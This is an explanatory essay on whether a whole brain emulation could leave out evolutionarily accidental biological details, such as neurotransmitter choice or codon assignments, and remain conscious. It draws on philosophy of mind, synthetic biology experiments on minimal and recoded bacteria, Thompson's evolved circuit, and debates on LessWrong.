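# Can accidental biological details be left out of an uploaded mind without losing consciousness?

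## What would it mean to drop a biological detail from an uploaded mind?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of reproducing a particular brain on artificial hardware, in enough detail that the copy thinks and acts as that brain would. Researchers who treat it as an engineering problem usually call it whole brain emulation, and the copy is called an "upload" or an "emulation". In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) put the number of people working directly on whole brain emulation at under 500 worldwide. By then, complete wiring diagrams existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, was about a cubic millimetre.

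Evolution builds on whatever is already there, so brains contain path-dependent details, which are features they have because of the order in which their lineage evolved, even though other features could have done the same job. Some people argue that an uploaded mind could leave out these accidental features and still be conscious. To judge this argument, we need to know what "leaving out" a detail involves, what the detail is inessential for, and how much of the original's consciousness the copy has to keep.

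### What an upload copies

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method as scanning one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes several versions. In the destructive version, which he thinks may come first, technicians freeze the brain and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer. In the gradual version, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn how each one behaves, and replace them one at a time.

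Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also mimics the internal causes that produce them. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

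Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its outputs. The system follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The original system's rule f determines its next state from its present state and inputs, and the present state determines the output. A second system, with states X(t) and rule F, simulates the original if, from a matching starting state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the original if the states of the two systems can also be paired so that F is the same rule as f.

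On this definition, a builder can drop a detail in two ways, which are easily confused. The builder can replace the detail with something made of different material that keeps the same place in the pattern, as when a voltage across a cell membrane becomes a number in a computer's memory. The pairing allows this because it doesn't depend on what the states are made of. The builder can also omit the detail by leaving its variable out of x, so that nothing in the copy corresponds to it. Every upload on artificial hardware replaces nearly everything. Neuroscience has not settled how much could also be omitted.

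The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a Nintendo emulator on a PC, which must reproduce the console's bitwise operations and its input and output, but can ignore the original circuits and the quality of their silicon. Engineers know which details they can leave out because the console's designers separated its operations from the hardware that carries them out. Nobody designed the brain, and nobody knows whether it has a similar separation, meaning a causally closed level of description whose present state and inputs predict its next state without any lower-level facts.

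Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels of detail, from large functional modules to quantum interactions between molecules. Level four describes neurons by their spikes (the brief electrical pulses they fire) and the state of their synapses. Level five adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and level six adds the concentrations of signalling chemicals. In an informal poll of a small group at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind their report, most guesses fell between levels four and six, though two participants thought that parts of levels eight or nine, at the scale of protein complexes, might be necessary at first. Seventeen years after the report, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the choice of necessary details as unresolved, and think that only modelling and experiment together can settle it.

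### Roles and the things that fill them

The claim that an upload could be conscious usually rests on a distinction between a system's pattern of causes, called its functional organisation, and the material that carries it. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a functional organisation by the number of components, the possible states of each, how each component's state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components' states. This specification leaves out what the components are made of, whether neurons or silicon. A physical thing *realises* the organisation if it divides into parts whose causes and effects match the specification, and whatever fills a given role is that role's realiser.

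The answer depends on the level of detail at which the brain is described. A very coarse description treats the brain as two components, the left and right hemispheres, and many things nothing like brains could match it. Chalmers therefore asks for a description detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and suspects that the level of individual neurons is detailed enough.

A mental state is multiply realisable if different physical things can realise it. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as an example. Humans have it through the hippocampus, bees have it through quite different structures called mushroom bodies, and a silicon implant might one day support it too. Philosophers dispute some of the biological cases. For example, when experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory part of the brain, the animals could see. But Polger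 reports that critics pointed out that these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their auditory cortex had grown some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex. These differences make the experiment weak evidence that the same function can run on different material.

Functionalism is the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to it. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini distinguishes this view from computationalism, which adds that the organisation is computational. Computational functionalism combines the two. Applied to consciousness, it holds that running the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever runs it. The distinction matters for uploads because someone could agree that only organisation counts and still doubt that a program can have the brain's organisation. Chalmers concedes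 that if a neuron's behaviour turned out not to be computable, no program could duplicate it.

Accepting computational functionalism might not justify leaving any biological detail out of an upload. The LessWrong post *two flavors of computational functionalism* separates a theoretical version of the view, on which a simulation perfect down to the atoms would have the same experience as the brain, from a practical version, on which a coarser simulation would too, running in real time on a classical computer that fits on Earth. The atom-level simulation includes every biological detail, so the case for leaving some out depends on the practical version. Simulating every atom would also take an absurd amount of computation. By the post's estimate, even the less demanding approximate methods need around 10^75 operations for each time step.

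Classical hardware computes without relying on quantum coherence, the fragile condition that quantum computers use. All electronics depends on quantum physics in some sense, but the definition concerns only how the machine computes. Classical hardware includes both digital computers and neuromorphic chips. A digital computer would store each neuron as a set of numbers and update them by following a program, and no part of the machine need correspond to a particular neuron. Neuromorphic chips have circuits patterned on neurons and synapses, so physical components can stand in for cells and act directly on one another. Some of these chips use a continuously varying voltage to represent a neuron's voltage, while others are digital inside. Someone who thinks consciousness needs the right physical pattern of causes, and not just the right numbers in the right order, could reject an upload on a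 digital computer but accept one on a neuromorphic chip.

### Non-essential for what?

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, such as what it is like for it to see red or have a headache. This is different from being awake, being clever or being able to talk about one's feelings, though in humans these usually go along with it.

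A biological detail can be non-essential for survival, for thought and behaviour, or for consciousness. Chalmers explains why evidence about life or intelligence does not simply carry over to consciousness. Complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might be enough to tell whether it is alive and intelligent, but seems to leave open whether it has experiences, and no instrument measures consciousness directly. The engineering literature mostly deals with thought and behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom include conscious experience among their success criteria but decline to examine it, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out entirely. In both reports, a "necessary" detail is therefore one needed to reproduce the brain's activity and behaviour correctly.

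A biological detail can be arbitrary in origin and still be indispensable today. When a neuron fires, it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter at its synapses, which changes the voltage of the next cell. The main neurotransmitter that excites other neurons is glutamate in vertebrate brains but acetylcholine in insect brains, so at first glance, the choice looks like an accident of evolutionary history. Yet a mammal whose neurons stopped releasing glutamate would soon stop breathing, because so much else in its body now relies on that molecule. A feature locked in this way is called a frozen accident.

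It seems that a biological detail can be dropped without changing thought or behaviour, provided that something else takes over its role. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, Chalmers imagines replacing a single neuron with a silicon chip. Transducers turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the chip's output back. When a second chip replaces the neighbouring neuron, a digital connection can replace the transducers between the two chips. Once every neuron in the brain has been replaced this way, no neurotransmitters are left, yet each chip responds as its neuron did and the person behaves as before.

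Chalmers stipulates that the chips match the neurons, but nobody has done the experiment. His thought experiment removes the molecule and keeps its effects. Zanichelli and colleagues count the identity of the neurotransmitter and the types of receptor that detect it among the molecular features that determine how strong a synapse is and how excitable a neuron is. They add that electron microscopy, the standard way of mapping the wiring, captures very little of this. An upload built from wiring alone could have every connection in place and still get the signals wrong. Even if the molecule can be replaced, the upload may still need the information about it.

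Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness needs the molecule. Chalmers thinks it doesn't, because he holds that experience depends on organisation. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biological properties that computation alone does not supply. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, quotes a 2022 remark by the philosopher Ned Block that the only systems we can be sure are sentient do most of their information processing by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that it would be foolish to suppose this is unimportant. This is fairly weak evidence against chips, because the same systems share many other features, such as being made of cells, and nobody knows which of them matter. But it shows why a perfect match in behaviour would not settle the disagreement.

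Pelczar contrasts Block with another philosopher, Rosa Cao. On Cao's account, biology matters only for what it does, but nothing non-biological can do everything it does. This is a fine-grained form of functionalism. If it is right, Chalmers's chip cannot exist, and the molecule is essential for function.

### How much of the original's consciousness must remain?

"Without losing consciousness" can be a weak requirement or a very strict one. The weakest version requires only that the upload has some experience, however strange. A stricter version requires the same kind of experience as the original, so that the upload sees red where the original saw red and feels an ache where the original felt one. The strictest requires exactly the same stream of experience, moment by moment.

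Philosophers already argue separately about whether a system has experience and what that experience is like. According to the "absent qualia" objection to functionalism (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), a system could have the brain's organisation and feel nothing. According to the "inverted qualia" objection, it could have that organisation and feel something different, such as seeing blue when it looks at a ripe tomato. If only the inverted case were possible, an upload might not need glutamate to have experience, but might still need it to have the same kind of experience as the original. Chalmers rejects both possibilities, but he agrees that if an upload has experience, it does not immediately follow that its experience is the same as the original's, and he offers a further argument that it is.

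The strictest standard, that an upload have the same stream of experience as the original, is hard to meet because tiny differences at the start may grow into large ones. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically in this way, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics. If leaving out a detail shifts one spike by a millisecond, the upload may soon have different thoughts from the original. But the brain is also noisy, so if it could be started twice from the same state, the two runs would presumably diverge too. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, which would make the upload's course practically indistinguishable from one the original might have taken. An upload could pass that test and have exactly the original's kind of experience, but still not have the same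 stream.

None of these standards settles whether the upload would *be* the person whose brain was copied. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same conscious states as he does but is a different person. The question of personal identity can be set aside here.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate was 90% that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The participants judged brain simulations the most likely kind to support it. These estimates concern only whether a system could have any experience, not whether its experience would be like a particular human's. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important.

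## Which arbitrary details has evolution left in living things, and can they be removed?

Biologists know arbitrary details best in the machinery that cells use to make proteins, and have gone furthest in removing them there. DNA is a string written in four chemical letters, and a cell reads a gene in groups of three letters called codons. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 each stand for one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, and the other three mark where a protein ends. This table of meanings is the genetic code, and almost every organism uses the same one.

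### The genetic code as a frozen accident

In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that the genetic code was a frozen accident, meaning that chance largely determined which codon stood for which amino acid and the assignments soon became impossible to change. *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents* explains that they froze because a new meaning for a codon would immediately affect many proteins. Crick thought that any such change would kill the organism or put it at a severe disadvantage, according to *On the Uniqueness of the Standard Genetic Code*.

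Human mitochondria, the compartments that supply cells with energy, are one exception to the standard genetic code. They have a little DNA of their own, in which a codon that normally ends a protein stands for the amino acid tryptophan. This DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so changing a codon's meaning there disturbs much less than it would in the rest of the cell. But the code has stayed mostly stable for over three billion years (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017, *What Froze the Genetic Code?*).

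The evidence that the code is frozen is therefore strong, but it is much less clear that the code is an accident. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (2017) recounts that biologists noticed regularities in the code as soon as they had completed its table in 1965. Codons that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or for chemically similar ones, so a single copying mistake tends to do limited damage. According to the error minimisation theory, described in *Interplay of Fidelity and Diversity in the Evolution of the Genetic Code* (2025), natural selection produced this arrangement. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives in 1998 and found only one that was better at limiting the effect of errors. Later searches found other codes that do better. The arrangement might instead be a side effect of how the code grew, if new amino acids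 took over codons from similar older ones.

Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, tested the theory using protein-making machinery assembled outside cells. They built ten alternative codes by giving extra codons to three amino acids. In theory, most of these codes should have made mutations more harmful. The researchers then put random mutations into three genes, averaging about three to eight per gene, and measured how well the proteins worked. The mutations did about as much damage under every code.

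This counts against the theory, but not decisively. Because only three amino acids could move, the ten codes covered just 18% to 51% of the range of error severity among a million random codes, depending on which chemical property was used to measure it. A difference too small to detect in a test tube might still matter to living cells over millions of generations. It seems that many codes would have worked about as well as the actual one, even if selection helped to rule out the worst.

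### How a part becomes indispensable

The biologist François Jacob's 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering* argued that evolution works less like an engineer, who can choose materials to suit a plan, than like a tinkerer, who uses whatever is available. One of his examples was the human brain, in which a large new cortex grew on top of much older structures without replacing them. He compared this to fitting a jet engine to a horse cart. Tinkering explains why organisms acquire odd features, but we also need to know why they keep them.

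Part of the answer may be constructive neutral evolution, a theory Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains it as a way for complexity to build up through steps that bring no benefit. Suppose protein B happens to stick to protein A, with no benefit at first. A mutation then occurs that would make A unstable on its own. Natural selection would tend to remove this mutation if B were absent, but B holds A together, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. The cell now needs B, although it works no better than before. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* calls this an "accidental dependency".

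This process rarely reverses. B would become unnecessary again only if the particular mutation that weakened A were reversed, whereas many different mutations could create further dependencies. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* therefore compares the process to a ratchet. Some dependencies also make others more likely. For example, once a cell has machinery that corrects errors in its genetic messages, its genes can accumulate errors that would otherwise be fatal, and the cell can no longer survive without the machinery. *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes* applies the same reasoning to Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide.

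It is often hard to tell whether a particular feature arose in this way, because an essential feature looks much the same today whether it began as a useful addition or a harmless one. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list many parts of cells that may have done so.

Generative entrenchment is the philosopher William Wimsatt's term for how a feature becomes harder to change as later features come to depend on it. *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment* illustrates this with the embryos of fish, birds and mammals, which look strikingly similar early in development because a change at that stage would disturb everything that follows. However, embryologists have found that the resemblance is closest partway through development, and that the very first stages differ a good deal. A feature's entrenchment depends on how much else relies on it, which doesn't always match how early it appears.

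An entrenched feature doesn't have to be good at its job. But a designer can't tell from its history alone whether it is safe to remove, because even if it began as an accident, other parts may have come to depend on it.

### Two apparent accidents in nervous systems

Glutamate is the main excitatory neurotransmitter in vertebrate brains, while acetylcholine is the main one in insect brains. The roles are reversed where nerves meet muscles, with vertebrates using acetylcholine and fruit flies using glutamate. Either chemical can therefore do either job for fast signalling.

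Neither animal could switch neurotransmitters by changing the chemical alone. A neuron needs a way to make or collect its neurotransmitter, the next cell needs receptors that respond to it, and something has to clear it from the gap between them. The receptors may also do more than relay a signal. In vertebrates, one type of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, opens fully only if glutamate arrives when the receiving cell is already active, and many forms of learning rely on this. If a builder used a different chemical, the new receptors would have to behave the same way.

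The light-sensitive cells of the eye are a second example. In the dark, the rods and cones of a vertebrate eye let positive ions in through open channels and steadily release glutamate. Light sets off a chain of reactions that closes the channels, so the voltage inside the cell falls and the cell releases less glutamate. In a fly's eye, light opens channels instead, so the voltage rises and the cell releases more of its neurotransmitter, histamine.

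This difference probably reflects ancestry. Both types of light-sensitive cell are very old, and the marine ragworm *Platynereis* still has both, with the insect type in its eyes and the vertebrate type in its brain. The human retina also contains a few cells whose voltage rises in response to light, and these help set the body clock. So a rise in voltage can work in a vertebrate eye, even though rods and cones happen to use a fall.

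The rest of the visual system depends on that arrangement. Some of the cells that receive signals from rods and cones become more active when glutamate falls, and others when it rises, which gives the brain separate signals for brightening and dimming. If an engineer reversed only the response of the rods and cones, the brain would receive the signal for dimming whenever a light came on. If the engineer also reversed the responses of the cells that receive their signals, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before.

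These comparisons are good evidence that different parts can serve similar functions in a nervous system. They can't show whether swapping one part for another would affect consciousness, because nobody knows whether flies are conscious.

### Removing codons and genes from bacteria

The genetic code is a natural place to try removing details because it contains duplicates. The amino acid serine, for example, has six codons. In 2019 Jason Chin's group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge reported a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that did without two of them and one of the three stop codons. The researchers replaced these codons at about 18,000 places in the genome with others of the same meaning, so the proteins should have stayed the same. *Trimming the genomic fat* describes how they assembled the new DNA in 37 fragments of around 100,000 letters each and substituted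 these for the bacterium's own.

The resulting strain, Syn61, was alive. Taylor reported in *Most Extensive Synthetic Genome Project to Date* that its cells were slightly bigger than ordinary ones and grew more slowly. In a rich medium, its population took about 1.6 times as long to double as the parent strain's.

The same laboratory then removed seven codons from *E. coli*: four of the six for serine, two of the four for alanine, and one stop codon (Robertson, Rehm and colleagues, *Escherichia coli with a 57-codon genetic code*). Each codon appears in thousands of places, so the team had to build the genome from scratch (Zimmer, *New York Times*, 2025). The resulting strain, Syn57, was announced in 2025 and required more than 100,000 changes. According to Smithsonian magazine, it grows four times more slowly than normal *E. coli*, though the researchers expect to speed it up.

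Some duplicate codons did more than specify an amino acid, so replacing them with synonyms could harm the cell. Some parts of the genome did not tolerate the change, and changing others stunted the cell's growth. The team had to find out what else these codons did and provide for it in another way. *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life* (2025) describes several of these repairs. The team altered the beginnings of some genes, where the choice of codon can affect how much protein the cell makes. They also separated genes that overlapped, because overlapping genes share letters and a change that is harmless to one can damage the other.

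In 2026, researchers at Columbia, Harvard and MIT tried to remove isoleucine, one of the 20 amino acids and a more basic component than a synonym. They started by redesigning the proteins of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins. Using AI tools that predict how a protein will fold, they found substitutes for all 382 isoleucines in these proteins. TechRadar's *Grâce à l’IA, des scientifiques créent une forme de vie synthétique* reports that 18 of 50 test strains grew normally. The team then combined 21 redesigned proteins in one strain, which grew more slowly than ordinary bacteria.

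The new strain still uses isoleucine outside the ribosome, and *E. coli* has about 4,000 different proteins, so TechRadar exaggerates when it calls the strain the first organism with fewer than 20 amino acids. The strain did remain genetically stable for over 450 generations without reverting to isoleucine in the redesigned proteins, according to in.gr's *Βακτήριο που σχεδιάστηκε με ΑΙ παραβιάζει βασικό κανόνα της ζωής* (2026). This suggests that the substitutes work reasonably well, at least in the laboratory.

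All of these projects replaced what they removed. The J. Craig Venter Institute tried removing genes without replacing them. In 2016 its researchers announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with 473 genes, which they made by cutting down a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides* that had 901. Their first design, based largely on what biologists already knew about the genes, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes throughout the genome to see which the cell needed.

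Even this test could mislead the team, because two genes sometimes do the same essential job, so a cell can survive losing either but not both. Other genes were not strictly necessary for life, but cells barely grew without them. The team had to keep many of these, and the finished cell still took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for its parent. The team did not know what 149 of the finished cell's 473 genes did.

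Slow growth after a removal doesn't prove the missing part was irreplaceable. In a later experiment, a version of the minimal cell evolved for 2,000 generations and regained the fitness it had lost when researchers shrank its genome. The lost genes did not come back, so mutations in the remaining ones must have compensated. Gene pairs point to a more serious problem for simplifying a brain, because tests that remove one detail at a time can make two details each look dispensable when the brain needs at least one of them.

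### An evolved circuit that used the quirks of its chip

In an electronic circuit evolved for a single task, researchers can separate what a part is for from how it happens to work, which is hard to do in bacteria. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can connect in different patterns. He set aside a corner of 100 cells and looked for a circuit that could distinguish two tones, giving one steady voltage for 1 kHz and another for 10 kHz.

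A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings, tried each one on the real chip, and scored it by how much the circuit's average output differed between the two tones. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from the higher-scoring strings, by mixing pairs and flipping a few bits at random. The program repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

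The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no external parts that could measure time. Each cell passed on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second. But after about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at a constant value without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 had to remain active, and some of these had no wired path to the output. The signal from one of them went nowhere, yet the circuit performed very badly when Thompson held that cell constant. He suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A wiring diagram would show neither effect, so somebody who copied the circuit from its diagram and left out the unconnected cells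 would remove parts it needed.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. In a test reported in his 1997 paper, Thompson moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. Popular accounts often claim that the circuit failed on other chips. Thompson suspected that it would, but this test used the same chip.

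None of these quirks is necessary for distinguishing the two tones. Thompson says the task would be trivially easy for a circuit with a clock. The circuit could count the clock's ticks during each cycle of the tone, and the slower tone would give about ten times as many. It would not rely on stray effects between neighbouring cells, and an engineer could build it on any suitable chip.

Evolution doesn't always produce this kind of dependence either. In a later experiment, Thompson and Paul Layzell made a clock signal available and tested each circuit under a range of physical conditions. The circuit that evolved used the clock, and a digital simulation of it behaved exactly as the physical circuit did. Brains also have to keep working as their temperature and chemistry vary, but we don't know whether this has made them equally easy to describe without their physical details.

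The unconnected cells in Thompson's first circuit were accidents of one evolutionary run. The circuit depended on them, but an engineer starting again would not need them. A detail of a brain could likewise have arisen by accident and become essential to that brain, yet be unnecessary in one redesigned from scratch. However, the engineer can leave out the cells only because nothing except the circuit's task has to be preserved. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the engineer's clocked circuit would simulate the evolved one without emulating it, since it produces the same output by a different internal process. An upload built this way might behave like the original person and still lack whatever part of the brain's internal process consciousness depends on.

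## How does the argument from evolution to uploading work?

Evolutionary accident has been part of the case for artificial minds for decades. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) described the belief behind artificial intelligence research that, beyond a certain level of detail, how the brain does its work makes no difference to a mind. On this view, the best examples of minds so far are carbon-based only because of "constraints of evolution and possibly historical accidents".

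Chalmers then explained how this belief leads to functionalism. He called it a very short step from functionalism to computationalism, which requires only the further belief that a computer can reproduce any abstract pattern of causes. But he noted that the physicist Roger Penrose seemed to accept functionalism and not computationalism, because Penrose thought that no algorithm could capture certain causal properties of the mind.

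The fact that every known mind is biological is only weak evidence that minds have to be. If only carbon chemistry was available to evolution on Earth, every mind that evolved here would be biological whether or not minds have to be. This doesn't show that biology is unnecessary, so the argument for uploading needs further premises.

### The premises and the two conclusions

The argument can be written out like this:

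1. Some features of the human brain are path-dependent, so other features could have done the same jobs.
2. Consciousness depends on the jobs that the brain's features do, and not on which features do them.
3. Therefore, some features of the brain could give way to others without loss of consciousness.
4. Every biological feature missing from an upload either has its job done by something else in the upload, or did nothing that consciousness depends on.
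5. Therefore, an upload could lack all of these features and still be conscious.

Statement 3 is the weak conclusion that some details could be left out. Uploading requires the strong conclusion, statement 5, that every detail the hardware omits could be left out. Glutamate and acetylcholine swap roles between vertebrates and insects, which is good evidence for premise 1. Premise 2 is a form of functionalism, and comparing species can't establish it.

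The strong conclusion follows from premises 2 and 4 without premise 1. If an upload still does everything consciousness depends on, it doesn't matter whether the features it lacks were accidents of evolution or the best possible solutions. Evolutionary history therefore serves only as evidence for premise 4, on the reasoning that because so many biological details are arbitrary, the ones an upload lacks probably are too.

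Going from leaving out some biological details to leaving out all of them is a large step. The bacterium Syn57 does without seven codons, but this does not show that a bacterium could do without DNA. Even if researchers showed that a brain could lose any one detail on a long list, it might not be able to lose them all, because some might back each other up, like the gene pairs in the minimal bacterium. An upload would also lack many features that nobody has tested, because a digital computer has no cells, membranes or neurotransmitters.

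Someone can therefore accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, recognises that life need not be carbon-based, so he can treat carbon as an accident of life on Earth. But he also argues that a conscious artefact may have to be more like a biological system than a conventional digital computer is. If he is right, many chemistries might support consciousness, but an upload on a digital computer might still not be conscious.

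### One important detail among many

In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean uses evolution to argue against uploading, at least on any computer that would fit on Earth. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. A brain only ever has to run one mind, so there was no selection pressure to keep the mind's operations separate from the tissue that carries them out. Separation also uses more energy. McLean reports that neuromorphic computers, which fit hardware and software together more closely, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors.

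He compares evolution to a hurried programmer who adds each new feature by changing whatever code is already there. The program works, but its parts soon depend on one another in ways nobody planned. So the tinkering that makes premise 1 plausible is also a reason to doubt premise 4, though it doesn't show how much the brain's parts depend on one another.

McLean lists many things besides the firing of other neurons that can affect when a neuron fires. They include temperature, blood flow, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. One reader objected that this showed only that each mechanism might matter, and suggested that a simulation without ATP might just have one less source of error. McLean agreed that the case for each mechanism was tenuous on its own, but answered that there are so many candidates that one of them probably matters.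 The exchange also appears in *All of EuanMcLean's Comments + Replies*.

McLean gives no numbers, but a simple example shows why his reply has some force. Suppose there are 100 candidate details, each with a 2% chance of being essential, and suppose these chances are independent. The chance that a given detail is inessential is 0.98, so the chance that all 100 are inessential is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance that at least one is essential is therefore:

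1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

So somebody who is 98% confident that each detail is inessential should be only 13% confident that an upload could omit all of them. The result is sensitive to the starting figure. If they were 99.8% confident about each detail, they should be about 82% confident that an upload could omit them all.

The number of candidates is also somewhat arbitrary. ATP could count as one detail or several, since it can affect neurons in several ways. Splitting it into four shouldn't make it more likely that something about ATP is essential, so each part would need a smaller probability than ATP had as a single detail.

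The assumption that the details are independent is harder to defend. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the brain is robust, meaning that its larger patterns of activity absorb small molecular disturbances and none of the 100 details is essential, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, in which case each detail has a 20% chance of being essential. Each detail still has a 2% chance overall (10% of 20%). But a detail can be essential only if the brain is fragile, so the chance that at least one is essential falls from 87% to about 10%. If the details were either all essential or all inessential, that chance would be just 2%.

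There is some reason to think they are linked in this way. Seth Herd, who reports a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, argued in one of McLean's exchanges that if consciousness required every one of these interactions, the brain would be highly unreliable. People would lose consciousness near a magnet, or whenever the balance of salts in their blood was slightly off. But people stay conscious through fevers, missed meals and moderate doses of many drugs. This suggests that consciousness does not depend on the exact values of many molecular quantities.

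However, consciousness might survive variation in a detail but not its absence. People remain conscious over a range of blood oxygen levels, but not without oxygen. And since one detail may compensate for the loss of another, an estimate of the chance that a detail is essential should assume that everything else the upload lacks is removed too. McLean's reply seems enough to undermine confidence in premise 4, but the figure of 87% shouldn't be taken as an estimate.

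### What if the important details are cheap to include?

In a comment on McLean's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepted for the sake of argument that some of these details matter. He pointed out that McLean also had to show that simulating them would take a lot of computing power, because otherwise a builder could just add them. Hatfield-Dodds expected that a practical simulation could include enough of them, in simplified form, that it would differ from him no more than he does from his usual self when very short of sleep. He thought this would probably be enough for consciousness.

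McLean replied that the work of modelling grows because each detail brings others with it. The speed at which ATP spreads depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and random heat motion, among other things. Leaving these influences out makes a model less accurate, but including them means also accounting for whatever affects them. This reply assumes that the model must follow each influence closely. If a single number could stand in for the combined effect of heat on ATP, including that effect would take almost no extra work.

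Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, gave an example of a detail that matters but is easy to supply. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a program estimates a quantity by using a long stream of random numbers between 0 and 1. Almost any random stream will work. If the true answer is 8.00, one stream might give 7.98 and another 8.01. But if a programmer replaces every number with the average, 0.5, the program loses the randomness it depends on and might give 942.

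Some molecular fluctuations in the brain might only supply randomness, in which case an upload could use a random number generator instead of tracking the molecules. In his replies to Byrnes, McLean accepted the point about Monte Carlo methods but said he was worried about influences that carry systematic information from lower levels into the mind's operations, not about random noise. The exchange doesn't settle how many such influences the brain has, which is a question for neuroscience.

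How much a builder must include also depends on how closely the upload's experience must match the original's. Another reader objected that McLean had gone from arguing that a particular mind is hard to copy perfectly to arguing that no emulation could be conscious. McLean answered that he was disputing only the claim that a practical simulation would have the same conscious experience as the brain it copied. A missing detail that slightly changed the upload's moods would count against that claim, but it would be no reason to think the upload felt nothing.

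Hatfield-Dodds's answer makes the strong conclusion easier to defend. Premise 4 requires only something that does ATP's job, and a variable in the program can do that even though the hardware has no ATP. But the builder still has to discover which variables to include. The makers of the minimal bacterium learned that their first design lacked something essential because it failed to produce a living cell. An upload that lacked something essential to consciousness but not to behaviour would not fail in such an obvious way.

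A variable that represents ATP is also not ATP. It can perform ATP's function in the simulation, but this helps preserve consciousness only if consciousness depends on that function, as premise 2 claims.

### Would natural selection tie consciousness to function?

Natural selection might offer some support for premise 2. It favours brain processes for their effects on survival and reproduction, regardless of what those processes consist of. If consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must do something, and perhaps anything else that did the same thing would be conscious too.

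In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued against the view that consciousness accompanies the brain's activity without affecting it. Thomas Huxley had compared consciousness to a steam locomotive's whistle, which has no influence on the engine. James observed that pleasant experiences mostly go with things that are good for an animal, and painful ones with things that are bad for it. For example, eating when hungry feels good, and being burned hurts.

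If feelings had no effects, an animal that found burns delightful would pull away from a fire just as quickly as one that found them agonising, and would leave just as many offspring. Selection could not favour either animal, so the match between what feels good and what is beneficial would be a remarkable coincidence. James concluded that feelings probably do influence behaviour. He knew of exceptions to the match, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy although it harms them, but he thought these exceptions involved experiences that were not vital or not universal.

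The match is only surprising if feelings could have been paired with brain processes differently. Perhaps a law of nature makes any process that drives an animal away from something feel unpleasant. Selection would then produce the match by favouring the right processes, even if the feelings did nothing. A functionalist could accept this explanation, because the law would link feelings to functions.

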